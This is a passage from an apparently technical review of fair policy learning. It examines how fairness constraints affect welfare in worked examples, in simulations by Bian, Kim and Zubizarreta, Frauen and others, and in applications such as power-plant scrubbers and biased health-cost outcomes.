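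The lemma no longer holds if the groups compete for places. Suppose the course has room for half the population. With the original effects, giving every place to women maximises both the overall average and the women's average. If men gain three months and women one, giving every place to men maximises the overall average, and women average 16 months while men average 23. Max-min fairness gives the places to women, who then average 17 months while men average 20. This lowers the overall average from 19.5 to 18.5. When places are limited, whether max-min fairness lowers the overall average can therefore depend on whether the worse-off group also gains most.

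It also fails under blindness, because one rule must then serve both groups. A second lemma from Frauen and colleagues shows that, under their version of action fairness, max-min fairness makes the two groups' averages equal if both groups include people whose treatment the policy could change in a way that helps group 0. Suppose a max-min fair policy gave group 0 the lower average. A small change in those people's treatment would raise that average while group 1 stayed ahead, so the policy wouldn't have been max-min fair.

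This fits the paper's simulated lending data, where the policy with both requirements gives the two groups the same average. The text says this policy leaves the worse-off group better off than the unrestricted optimum does. But the table shows 0.73 for that group under this policy and 0.74 under the unrestricted optimum, and the first lemma rules out an improvement on the true optimum. The worse-off group gains only compared with the policy that meets action fairness alone.

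### The fairest policy that wastes nothing

A decision maker can rule out levelling down by first limiting the choice to efficient policies. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) follow the medical principle "first do no harm" and choose the least unfair policy on the Pareto frontier, where neither group can gain without the other losing.

Each policy on the frontier maximises a weighted average of the two groups' gains, for some pair of weights. Ordinary policy learning weights the groups by their size. Viviano and Bradic instead choose the weights that give the least unfair policy. Their algorithm calculates the best weighted average for each of about √n pairs of weights, then searches for the least unfair policy whose weighted average is within a small tolerance of the best for at least one pair. For several measures of unfairness, they prove that the learned policy's excess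 unfairness shrinks in proportion to √(v/n), the same rate as ordinary regret.

They use a programme with limited places to explain why the frontier is needed. If unfairness is the difference between the groups' average gains, treating nobody is perfectly fair, since both gains are zero. The frontier excludes that policy because it leaves places empty. For example, suppose there are places for 40% of people, and two groups of equal size gain three months and one month per participant. Treating 20% of the first group and 60% of the second fills every place and gives both groups an average gain of 0.6 months.

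That policy is Pareto efficient, but it halves the overall gain. Giving all the places to the first group would have added 1.2 months per person instead of 0.6. Pareto efficiency ensures that any loss to one group benefits another, but it puts no useful limit on how large the loss can be.

How much the gap between groups can be reduced along the frontier depends on the class of rules. In the simulation of Bian and colleagues, a policy that may use S can give both groups their highest averages at once, so the frontier is a single point with a gap of 1.67. If the policy must be blind to S, the frontier runs from the rule that is best for group 1 to the rule that is best for group 0. The rule that is best for group 0 treats everyone with X₁ + X₂ below 2, giving the groups averages of 1.03 and 2.52, a gap of 1.50 and an overall value of 1.55. Both groups do better under this rule than if everyone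 were treated, although the gap is wider.

Viviano and Bradic apply their method to the 335 entrepreneurship programme applicants described in the section on targeting gains. The programme has at most 150 places, and the outcome is again work in a start-up. The table uses one of their two sets of covariates, which includes the applicant's major, school rank and years of entrepreneurship. The last column is calculated from the published group averages and the share of women.

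| Policy | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, may use sex | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 |
| Highest average, may not use sex | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| As above, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| Fair Policy Targeting, smallest difference in treatment rates | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.268 |

The third policy meets two fairness requirements but leaves both sexes worse off than the first, which is the harm Viviano and Bradic want to prevent. Their own policy avoids this by giving women more of the places. Under it, women do better and men do worse than under any of the other policies. Because men make up almost three-quarters of applicants, the overall average falls by 0.032, compared with only 0.017 under the third policy. The data include just 89 women, so an average near 0.4 for them has a standard error of at least 0.05, and the ranking could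 easily change in a new sample.

With the other set of covariates, the interview score and school rank, the same fairness measure selected the policy with the highest average welfare. The frontier for these covariates contains few distinct policies, so small changes in the weights don't change which policy is selected.

They also ran a simulation calibrated to these data. They fitted a model of the outcome, then repeated the following 500 times: draw 400 applicants from the real records and generate new outcomes from the model. They compared Fair Policy Targeting with a policy that maximised average welfare while keeping the difference in treatment rates below a strict or a looser limit. Under both limits, Fair Policy Targeting gave women a better average outcome and men a worse one, and it scored lower on unfairness. The unfairness score is the men's treatment rate minus the women's, so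 it can be negative. A policy that treats women at a higher rate than men therefore scores lower than one with equal rates, and a lower score does not necessarily mean that the rates were closer.

### When the worse-off group gains less

The worse-off group does not gain most from treatment in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, published in January 2026. Kim, Nethery and colleagues study which coal-fired power plants in the United States should install scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide emissions. Their data cover 459 plants and the 2005 death rates of 2.2 million people in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans, across 35,036 postal areas. They divide the areas into the poorest quarter and the rest, measuring poverty by the share of Medicare members who also qualify for Medicaid, the programme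 for people on low incomes.

A policy cannot treat the groups separately here, because wind carries each plant's emissions to many places. The researchers use a model of pollution transport to estimate how strongly each plant affects each area. To calculate an area's exposure to the policy, they add up these strengths for the plants with scrubbers and divide by the number of plants. The area's death rate changes in proportion to its exposure. Each plant therefore has one estimated effect on poor areas and another on the rest. Among the sets of plants that fit the budget and lie on the Pareto frontier, the method searches for the one that makes the two groups' average benefits as equal as possible.

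About 99% of scrubbers would reduce deaths overall, but poor areas would benefit less. The plants where a scrubber would save the most lives are therefore often those where it would widen the difference in benefits. At the same budget, the policy that maximises welfare prevents more deaths than the fair policy but has a larger disparity. It concentrates on certain plants in the Southeast and the centre of the country, none of which the fair policy prioritises.

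Kim and colleagues tested budgets from 10% to 100% of the cost of equipping every plant with scrubbers, which they estimate at $48.8 billion. Starting with no scrubbers, the smallest budget that allowed a fair policy was 12% of that sum, roughly the cost of the scrubbers already in place in 2005. When they kept those scrubbers and added to them, the smallest was 30%, because the earlier installations had created a disparity that only a much larger programme could offset.

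Every budget has a frontier, because some set of plants does best for any given pair of weights, and one policy on that frontier has the smallest disparity. A search that finds no policies at small budgets must therefore be imposing a further condition, such as a maximum disparity. The thresholds of 12% and 30% depend on that condition as well as on the plants.

In another set of runs, the researchers estimated the cost of fairness in money. They required the less poor areas to benefit at least as much as they would under the welfare-maximising policy with a 20% budget. The fair policy needed a 30% budget to meet this requirement. When the welfare-maximising policy had a 50% budget, the fair policy needed 60%. The difference in both cases is about $4.9 billion, but the true figure could be smaller because the tested budgets are ten percentage points apart. Even with the extra money, the disparity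 was larger than under the fair policy without this requirement.

The fairness measure in this study compares benefits, not death rates. If poor areas start with higher death rates, equal benefits leave that gap in place, and closing it would require a policy that helps poor areas more. Since treating most plants helps poor areas less, such a requirement would presumably reduce welfare even further. The published results don't include standard errors, so it is unclear how much of the disparity is noise in the estimated effects.

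The conflict is much sharper in the 1,000 simulated datasets that Kim and colleagues used to test their method before applying it. In the simulated population, 99.6% of scrubbers help one group and only 3.9% help the other. As the budget grows, the welfare-maximising policy equips more plants and the disparity widens, while the fair policy holds the disparity steady but gives up much of the total benefit. The researchers matched the simulation to the real share of plants with scrubbers and the real average death rate, but which group gains from a scrubber depends on the coefficients they chose for the treatment effect, not on those two figures. Similarly, a single coefficient of −0.8 produces the alignment in the simulation of Bian and colleagues.

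## How sample size, tolerance and reporting affect simulation results

A simulation's equations determine how much a fairness constraint truly reduces welfare, but researchers usually report the difference in welfare between two policies learned from simulated records. That difference also depends on how many records they drew, which rules they searched, which model they fitted and how much unfairness they tolerated.

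### When estimation error hides the cost

A learned policy falls short of the best policy of its kind by its regret, so the measured loss has three parts:

measured loss = true cost − regret of the unrestricted policy + regret of the fair policy.

A fairness requirement leaves fewer policies to choose from, which often reduces regret. If regret falls by more than the welfare gap between the best unrestricted policy and the best fair one, the learned fair policy achieves higher welfare than the learned unrestricted one.

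Suppose a job centre knows each person's sex and which of ten occupations they come from, and all 20 combinations are equally common. A course adds a month of work for people from five occupations and takes away a month for people from four. In the tenth, it adds a month for women and takes away a month for men. The best policy gains 0.55 months per person and the best blind policy, which ignores sex, gains 0.50, so blindness reduces the gain by 0.05 months.

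The centre has to estimate these effects from a trial that gives the course to half of the people in each combination. Months of work have a standard deviation of 4. An unrestricted policy needs 20 estimates, while a blind policy needs ten, each based on twice as many people. The table shows the expected gains when the centre gives the course wherever the estimated effect is positive.

| Records | Unrestricted policy | Blind policy | Measured loss |
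|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.204 | 0.241 | −0.037 |
| 2,000 | 0.444 | 0.465 | −0.021 |
| 20,000 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

With fewer than about 3,000 records, blindness appears to raise welfare. It helps because it forces the centre to pool men's and women's records, which is the right choice in nine of the ten occupations. The centre could get most of that benefit without a fairness rule by pooling the records wherever the estimates for men and women do not clearly differ.

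*Stable Policy Learning* (2026) uses the fact that a learned policy loses welfare only where the estimation error is at least as large as the treatment effect. It also shows that averaging policies learned from many subsamples makes welfare less variable. A fairness constraint would be less likely to improve welfare by accident if the benchmark were stabilised this way.

An apparent benefit from fairness also occurs in real data, where nobody knows the best policy. In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) trained treatment rules on a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient's country was among the 30 richest. Two methods with a fairness component kept an estimated 38.4% and 38.2% of patients alive and independent after six months, compared with 37.9% for the best method without one.

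The standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points measure variation across ten runs on the same trial. Only about a quarter of patients happened to receive what a given rule recommends, so the standard error for new patients is closer to 0.7 points. Errors partly cancel when two rules often agree, but a gap of half a point could still easily be due to chance. The comparison also mixes the effect of fairness with the effect of method, because the fair rules came from neural networks and the best unconstrained rule came from a penalised regression. There was also little unfairness to remove, since the unconstrained rule's disparity was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

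### How the rules and the fitted model set the benchmark

Limiting policies to a narrow class of rules lowers the benchmark, which is the value of the best unrestricted policy. In the simulated population of Bian and colleagues, the best unrestricted policy that uses only X₁ gains 0.574 over treating nobody, while the best policy with equal treatment rates gains 0.594. A researcher who used the first policy as the benchmark might conclude that equal treatment rates raise welfare.

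If the best constrained and unconstrained policies are chosen from the same class, the constraint can't raise welfare, but the size of the loss still depends on the class. If the class contains only uniform policies, action fairness doesn't reduce welfare. If it contains linear rules that can't use S, the best rule gains 0.674 and the best rule with equal treatment rates gains 0.493, so the loss is 27% of the gain instead of 16%.

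The right policy class also depends on the amount of data. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) allows the class to become more flexible as records accumulate, provided its complexity grows more slowly than the sample. The welfare loss from a fairness constraint, if measured with simple rules and a few hundred records, may therefore not apply to an agency with a million records and a more flexible class.

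Bian and colleagues avoid a lowered benchmark, since they search linear rules and the best policy in their population is linear. They also fit an outcome model of the same form as the equations that generated the data. This makes 200 records go a long way. When estimation errors are small, the expected regret of treating wherever the estimated effect is positive is roughly

½ × (density of treatment effects at zero) × (variance of the estimation error there).

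In this simulation, the density is about 0.30 and the variance about 0.1, so regret is about 0.015, or 2% of the gain. Exact blindness lowers welfare by about 0.03, so small samples alone are unlikely to have hidden this loss.

An analyst of real records doesn't know the correct form of the model, and a wrong form can hide the welfare loss from blindness. Suppose the analyst's model lets S shift the baseline outcome but not the treatment effect. The estimated effects then don't depend on S, so the "unrestricted" policy is already blind and the measured loss is exactly zero, although the true loss is 4.4% of the gain.

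### What a tolerance enforces

Exact fairness is hard to impose on estimates, so most methods accept policies that come close. Bian and colleagues score outcome unfairness in the same way as action unfairness, by averaging squared differences between people who share covariates but differ in S. Their method accepts policies whose scores are close to the lowest achievable combinations, within a tolerance of

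κ = c·√(log n / n).

They tried c = 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. With 200 records, κ then runs from 0.03 to 0.33.

These tolerances are looser than they look because the scores are squared. If women's chance of treatment were 18 percentage points higher than men's at every covariate value, action unfairness would be only 0.03. A score of 0.33 corresponds to a difference of 57 points. The best unrestricted policy scores 0.35, so a limit of 0.33 on action unfairness alone would barely constrain the choice of policy.

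However, the method limits the sum of the two unfairness scores. Under yes-or-no rules, this sum is lowest when everyone is treated, which gives an action unfairness of zero and an outcome unfairness of 0.49. Leaving both groups untreated at some covariate value raises the squared outcome gap there from 0.49 to 2.25, so each 1% of people left untreated uses up 0.0176 of the tolerance. The most valuable use of the tolerance is to leave the people with the highest X₁ + X₂ untreated, whatever their group. The table shows what this allows in the true population.

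| c | Tolerance at n = 200 | Share that can go untreated | Gain over treating nobody | Loss compared with the best policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.53 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 5% | 0.56 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 9% | 0.60 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 18% | 0.66 | 7% |

These policies are exactly blind, and the whole tolerance goes to relaxing outcome fairness. This fits the paper's finding that action unfairness was near zero at c = 0.2. Bian and colleagues also report that the results were not sensitive to c, whereas the loss in the table varies more than threefold. Policies learned from 200 records can differ from this calculation because the unfairness scores are estimates. The choice of denominator may also matter, since the same losses are only 3% to 11% of total value.

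The tolerance also shrinks as the sample grows. With 20,000 records, it would range from 0.004 to 0.045, and the method would have to treat almost everyone. The loss would approach 30% of the gain, so in this design more data would make the welfare loss from fairness look larger.

Researchers can also let the data determine the tolerance. *Mind the Gap* (2023), which studies policies for encouraging people to take up a treatment, splits the sample in two. It computes a separate tolerance for each constraint, finds a first solution, and then searches again only among policies with similar value and fairness. The error bound then depends on the variance of nearly optimal policies rather than the worst case over all policies, which allows tighter control of fairness.

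### A cost curve that passes through equal rates

Kim and Zubizarreta use a tolerance, δ, to limit the difference between the two groups' average estimated effects. The true averages are 2 and −2, so δ = 4 imposes no restriction. They vary δ across its whole range, learn policies from 2,000 simulated people, and measure welfare and unfairness on a separate sample of the same size.

A calculation from the simulation's equations shows why welfare hardly falls at first and then drops ever faster. If the fitted model can shift each group's estimates by a constant, the shift that least disturbs the fit subtracts (4 − δ)/2 in group 1 and adds the same amount in group 0. The policy then treats everyone whose shifted effect is positive.

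| δ | Treated in group 1 | Treated in group 0 | Welfare loss | Loss as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 0 | 0% |
| 3.5 | 58% | 42% | 0.018 | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.048 | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.123 | 12% |
| 0 | 28% | 72% | 0.295 | 28% |

Lowering δ from 4 to 3.5 closes three-quarters of the gap in treatment rates and reduces the welfare gain by 2%. At δ = 3 the rates are equal. Lowering δ below 3 opens a gap in the other direction, and this overcorrection causes most of the welfare loss.

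Kim and Zubizarreta's fitted policies lose only 0.13 at δ = 0, so their model must have shifted the estimates differently, possibly because the polynomial terms they list don't include a constant. Without one, it would be hard to raise all of group 0's estimates equally. Either way, a tolerance on estimated effects is a poor guide to how equally the policy treats the groups. Kim and Zubizarreta sensibly plot welfare against the policy's own measured unfairness.

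They also compare three estimators on samples of 2,000 and 10,000 people. Regret falls faster with sample size for the doubly robust estimator than for the two that rely on a single fitted model. If the tolerance stays fixed, running a simulation at several sample sizes helps separate the sources of loss, because the loss from estimation shrinks as the sample grows while the loss from the fairness constraint remains.

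### Comparing a learned policy with the best fair policy

Frauen and colleagues separate the two sources directly. They simulate 3,000 loan applicants, learn policies from 80% of them, evaluate the policies on the rest and compare the results with those of their oracle policies. The ranges in the table cover three ways of estimating policy value.

| Policy | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
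| Best unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Best with action fairness | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| Learned, action fairness | 1.01–1.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 1.43–1.45 |
| Learned, action fairness and a penalty on the outcome gap | 0.86–0.87 | 0.32–0.61 | 0.99–1.11 |
| Learned, action fairness and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The learned action-fair policies fall 0.22 to 0.23 short of the unrestricted optimum. Fairness accounts for 0.21 of this and estimation for 0.01 to 0.02, which is no more than the table's error margins. These figures may slightly understate the loss from estimation, because the learned policies kept about a tenth of the original disparity and may have gained some value from it.

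The results don't include an unrestricted policy learned from the same records, so they show the true welfare loss but not the loss a researcher would have measured without access to the true functions.

A penalty needs the same scrutiny as a tolerance, as the fourth row shows. The method maximises policy value minus λ times the gap between the groups' average outcomes, with λ = 0.5. Overall value is almost the same for all three estimators, but the remaining gap is 0.38 with one and 0.75 and 0.79 with the other two, so λ is a poor guide to how much fairness the policy achieved. Frauen and colleagues also vary λ from 0 to 2 and find that value falls as the gap narrows.

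They repeated the exercise with data from an Oregon experiment that offered public health insurance to about 30,000 uninsured low-income adults. The estimated value was 0.137 without restrictions and 0.130 with action fairness, with reported margins of 0.004 and 0.005. The rank correlation between sex and the policy's recommendations fell from 0.129 to 0.015 with action fairness. The best policies are unknown here, so the loss of 0.007 can't be divided between fairness and estimation.

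### Making an existing policy fair

Cui, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport Learning*, start with any learned score for which a positive value means treatment is recommended. They find each person's rank within their own group, look up the score at that rank in every group, and average these scores, weighting each by its group's share of the population. The new scores have the same distribution in every group, so the treatment rates are equal.

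If the score is the true treatment effect, this procedure gives the best policy with equal treatment rates. People at the cut-off rank have a new score of zero, so p₀·t₀ + p₁·t₁ = 0, which is the condition derived earlier for the best group thresholds. Another score could recommend the same treatments at first but rank people differently, which could make the resulting policy worse.

Cui and colleagues also state that the loss is at most a constant times the root mean squared distance between the old and new scores. This cannot hold for every score, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 shrinks the distance by the same factor without changing any decision or policy value. If the score is the treatment effect, the bound holds with a constant of one. The decision for a person changes only if their score crosses zero, so their treatment effect cannot be larger than the distance the score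 moved.

Even then, the bound can be loose. In the population of Bian and colleagues, it allows equal treatment rates to cause a loss of up to 0.69, almost the entire gain of 0.706, but the actual loss is 0.11.

For partial fairness, Cui and colleagues mix the old and new scores. The old score gets more weight for people with large effects, so most changed decisions affect people with little at stake. The decision maker sets the lowest acceptable ratio between the groups' treatment rates. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to the "80% rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to screen for employment discrimination. In Bian and colleagues' population, the best policy that meets this rule loses 9% of the gain, compared with 16% for exactly equal rates.

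In all four of the paper's simulations, S directly changes the treatment effect, which creates a strong conflict. Each of the 20 covariates is uniform between −5 and 5, and at most five affect the outcome. In the first simulation, the treatment effect is 2(X₁ + X₂) in group 1 and 2(X₁ + X₂) − 10 in group 0. S depends on X₁ and X₂ separately, but their sum has the same distribution in both groups.

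The best policy in that simulation treats 50% of group 1 and 12.5% of group 0, and gains 1.875 over treating nobody. The best policy with equal treatment rates treats everyone whose X₁ + X₂ exceeds 2.5, which is 28% of each group, and gains 1.406. Requiring equal rates therefore loses exactly a quarter of the gain, but only 4% of total value, because the outcome equation adds a constant of 10 for everyone.

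### What an informative simulation would report

Reporting six items would let readers distinguish a small welfare loss from one that the design or the method has hidden. The table shows which of these items three simulations report for their main results.

| Item | Bian and colleagues | Kim and Zubizarreta | Frauen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known optimum | Best rule stated, without its exact value | Unrestricted only | Unrestricted and action-fair |
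| Full cost curve | Four tolerances | Yes | For the outcome penalty only |
| Several strengths of correlation between X and S | No | No | No |
| Several fairness definitions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Targeting gain | No | No | No |
| Welfare by group | No | No | Yes |

All three simulations test only one strength of the link between covariates and group. So do the four designs of Cui and colleagues, which also use only one definition of fairness. Testing only one strength is a serious gap, because tripling the shifts in Bian and colleagues' design raises the loss caused by equal rates from 16% to 55% of the gain. None of the three simulations reports the targeting gain either, although a researcher can calculate it by evaluating two more policies, "treat everyone" and "treat nobody". It is 0.21 in Bian and colleagues' design and 1.05 in Kim and Zubizarreta's.

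Researchers can also explain why a constraint had little effect. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) studies how to allocate a service so that it reaches people in need while still allowing an estimate of its effect. It plots results with and without fairness constraints over a range of requirements for average utility. The constraints had only a "nominal cost", which was an increase in estimation variance, not a loss of welfare. The paper attributes the small size of this increase to similar distributions of utility in the two groups, so readers can expect a different result where the distributions are less alike.

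## When the recorded outcome is biased

The welfare losses calculated so far assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. If the records understate how much one group gains from treatment, the policy that maximises the recorded outcome treats too few people in that group, and a fairness constraint may extend treatment to some of those left out. Measured welfare then falls while true welfare rises. Unlike estimation error, this bias does not shrink as the number of records grows.

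### The same records with three different truths

Suppose a job centre offers a course that costs the equivalent of one month of work per participant. Half of the unemployed are women. In the records, gains from the course are spread evenly between zero and four months of work for men, and between zero and two for women. The policy that maximises the recorded outcome enrols everyone with a recorded gain above one month, which is 75% of men and 50% of women. Its recorded value after costs is 0.688 months per unemployed person. The best policy that enrols men and women at the same rate takes the two-thirds of each sex with the largest recorded gains, and its recorded value is 0.667 months. Requiring equal rates therefore appears to reduce the gain by 3%.

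Now suppose the records count only full-time jobs, and half of the extra work that women find is part-time. Women's true gains are then twice the recorded gains, and the centre should enrol 75% of each sex. The table compares this case with one in which the records are accurate and one in which women's true gains are half the recorded gains. All values are true values in months per person.

| Women's true gains | Best possible policy | Policy that maximises the recorded outcome | Same, with equal treatment rates | Effect of equal rates |
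|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the recorded gains | 1.125 | 1.063 | 1.111 | +0.049 |
| As recorded | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.667 | −0.021 |
| Half the recorded gains | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.444 | −0.056 |

The centre has the same records in every row, so it chooses the same policies and measures the same loss. When the records understate women's gains, equal rates recover more than three-quarters of the welfare lost to the error. The rest isn't recovered because the understated gains also lower the common rate to 67%, which shuts out some men who would benefit. When the records overstate women's gains, no woman actually gains enough to justify the cost of the course, and equal rates enrol even more women.

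The size of the error matters as well as its direction. In this example, equal rates raise true welfare only if women's true gains are more than 1.3 times the recorded ones. At 1.2 times, the records would still understate women's gains, but equal rates would lower true welfare.

The example also assumes that the records rank women correctly, so that equal rates bring in those who gain most. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a lending simulation in which the recorded outcome is too low by the same amount for everyone in one group. Equal rates remove all the group disparities, but according to the work this is an artefact of the uniform error. If the error also varies with another characteristic, the ranking within the group can be wrong, and equal rates may then favour the wrong people.

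### Simulations with label bias and selection bias

Most research on this problem concerns classifiers, which predict a label such as "qualified" or "not qualified". In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated data with a true label and a biased label for each person. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and tested them on both. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates and accuracy by the F1 score, which penalises missed positives and false alarms.

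The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than an ordinary one on the biased labels, but they scored higher on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. This result may look circular because the true labels were unrelated to group membership by design, but Wick and colleagues reply that fairness still does not guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random is also fair.

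They also used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from a Florida county. They treated the recorded reoffending as the truth and added label bias to it. The groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, so requiring equal selection rates imposed an equality that the "true" labels don't have. This requirement lowered accuracy on the "true" labels when the added bias was small and raised it when the bias was large enough. Equal rates in the job centre similarly help only when the error is large enough.

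Selection bias means that the training data are an unrepresentative sample. The researchers created it by making positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data, while keeping label bias at 20%. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Two fair classifiers that enforced equality on the training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. All three classifiers lost accuracy. A third fair classifier, which enforced equality on a large unlabelled sample without selection bias, stayed almost perfectly fair.

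One of the two classifiers that overcompensated used reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others. *How to be fair? (2024)* re-examines these experiments and reports that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias. The original selection experiment also included 20% label bias, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Label bias seems to do more damage than underrepresentation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies (2025)* compares removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data with relabelling some of that group's positives as negatives. Relabelling had a considerably larger effect on fairness, mainly because the classifiers then missed more of the group's true positives.

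### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a constraint can sometimes undo the bias completely. In their model, a disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population. The best classifier selects the same share of each group and errs at random on a share η of each. The training data leave out some members of the disadvantaged group and label a share ν of its remaining positives as negative.

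For example, let r = 1/3, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.6, with nobody missing. Of the disadvantaged people the best classifier selects, 80% are truly positive but only 32% have a positive label. The classifier with the highest accuracy on these labels therefore rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group.

Equal opportunity, in its usual sense, requires the classifier to select the same share of positives in each group. The best classifier still passes this test on the biased labels, because the mislabelling hits positives at random. A classifier that rejected the whole disadvantaged group would have to reject the whole advantaged group too, at a large cost in accuracy. If nobody is missing, the constraint recovers the best classifier exactly when

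1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.32. When people are also missing from the data, the theorem has two longer conditions. If r is at most 1/3 and η is below 1/4, both conditions hold for any degree of bias short of losing or mislabelling everyone.

Blum and Stangl conclude that requiring equal selection rates, by contrast, cannot recover the best classifier. In their counterexample, half of each group is truly positive and the labels are correct, but half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing from the data. The best classifier then selects half of the advantaged group but only a third of the disadvantaged people in the data, so it violates the constraint.

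This argument requires that people be missing from the data. If only the labels are wrong, the best classifier still selects the same share of each group, because selection rates don't depend on labels. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derive exact conditions for equal selection rates as well. When nobody is missing, these conditions simplify to the inequality above, so equal selection rates and equal opportunity work in the same cases.

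### What carries over from predictions to policies

These results don't transfer directly to policies, because a policy depends on treatment effects. The corresponding label would be whether a person gains from treatment, which nobody observes. An analyst therefore can't check equal opportunity directly, even with accurate outcomes, but can check equal treatment rates and blindness without any outcome data. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas the welfare loss from a wrong treatment depends on the size of the effect.

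Some errors in the recorded outcome cancel out when the analyst compares treated and untreated people. If women's recorded employment is two months too low whether or not they take a course, the estimated effect of the course is still correct. But the error does affect outcome fairness, because a policy that equalised the recorded averages for men and women would leave women two months ahead in reality.

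Other errors shrink the measured effect or reverse it. Suppose a course raises the share of women who find work from 50% to 60%. If the records omit a fifth of women's jobs, the recorded shares become 40% and 48%, and the measured effect falls from 10 percentage points to 8. If the records omit a fifth of the jobs only among women who took the course, perhaps because it leads to self-employment, the recorded shares become 50% and 48%, and the course appears harmful.

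Shrinking every effect in a group by the same proportion does not change which effects are positive, so the best policy stays the same if treatment is free and places are unlimited. The job centre's policy changed because the course had a cost, and a shortage of places would change it in a similar way. In either case, as in the classification results, a constraint can bring a policy closer to the true optimum if the bias created the gap between the groups.

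### Health-care costs as a stand-in for need

A biased outcome can mislead even when a system predicts it accurately. For example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for its care programme, and doctors considered other patients above the 55th.

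The algorithm did not use race. It predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

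They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on different outcomes. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the algorithm predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. These top-scoring patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first algorithm and 12.1% under the second. If performance is measured by cost, the recorded outcome, then switching to the better measure of need appears to reduce it by more than a quarter.

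Equal treatment rates would have made matters worse here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the programme already selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. Equalising the rates would have lowered the Black share to 11.9%, further from the 46.5% in the simulation. The recorded outcome understated Black patients' needs, which were so much greater that the recorded gap, though in their favour, was too small. Correcting the outcome helps in this situation because it widens that gap, whereas an equal-rate constraint would close it.

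Even a count of chronic conditions measures how much care a patient needs, not how much the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. If that assumption is wrong, ranking patients by illness could still give places to patients who would benefit less than those left out.

### Policies learned for a hypothetical fair world

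Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, try to remove unfairness from the data before choosing a policy. One of their examples is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which calls need a visit. Users of the method first decide which causal paths from race to decisions and outcomes are unacceptable. They might reject a direct effect of race on the decision but accept an effect through behaviour that predicts abuse.

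The method then estimates a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the observed one in which the unacceptable effects are zero or close to it. It does this by changing the estimated distributions of the sensitive attribute and of the characteristics through which that attribute may legitimately act. It then finds the best policy for that world. Real callers still come from the unfair world, so the policy averages over the values of these characteristics that they might have had in the fair world, or draws new values at random, instead of using their actual values.

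In a simulation of 5,000 people with two successive decisions, the researchers compared fair and unrestricted policies using two learning methods.

| Learning method | Existing policy | Unrestricted policy | Fair policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which models expected outcomes | 4.82 | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Value search, which compares policies directly | 4.82 | 7.62 | 6.27 |

The fair policies lose almost half of the improvement over the existing policy. The cost of fairness, as defined earlier, compares two policies chosen for the same population, so this drop does not measure it. A value calculated in the fair world describes people with different characteristics, who might have different outcomes even if nobody received treatment. Even when evaluated in the actual population, the fair policy may fall short of the best policy that meets the same requirement there, because it was optimised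 for another population. The difference between the two values could therefore overstate or understate the true cost, and the usual proof that the cost is not negative does not apply.

Nabi and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS data on 5,278 defendants. The data contain no measure of welfare, so the researchers had to invent one, with a parameter for how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain anyone. As this parameter rose, both the fair and the unrestricted policy went from detaining fewer people than existing practice to detaining more. For most values, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it.

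### Finding out how large the error is

Researchers can measure the error directly if they have a second, more reliable outcome for some of the same people. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used records of 856 students that show who passed an exam. Earlier researchers had also primed people against male students and asked them to predict the results, which produced a set of biased labels.

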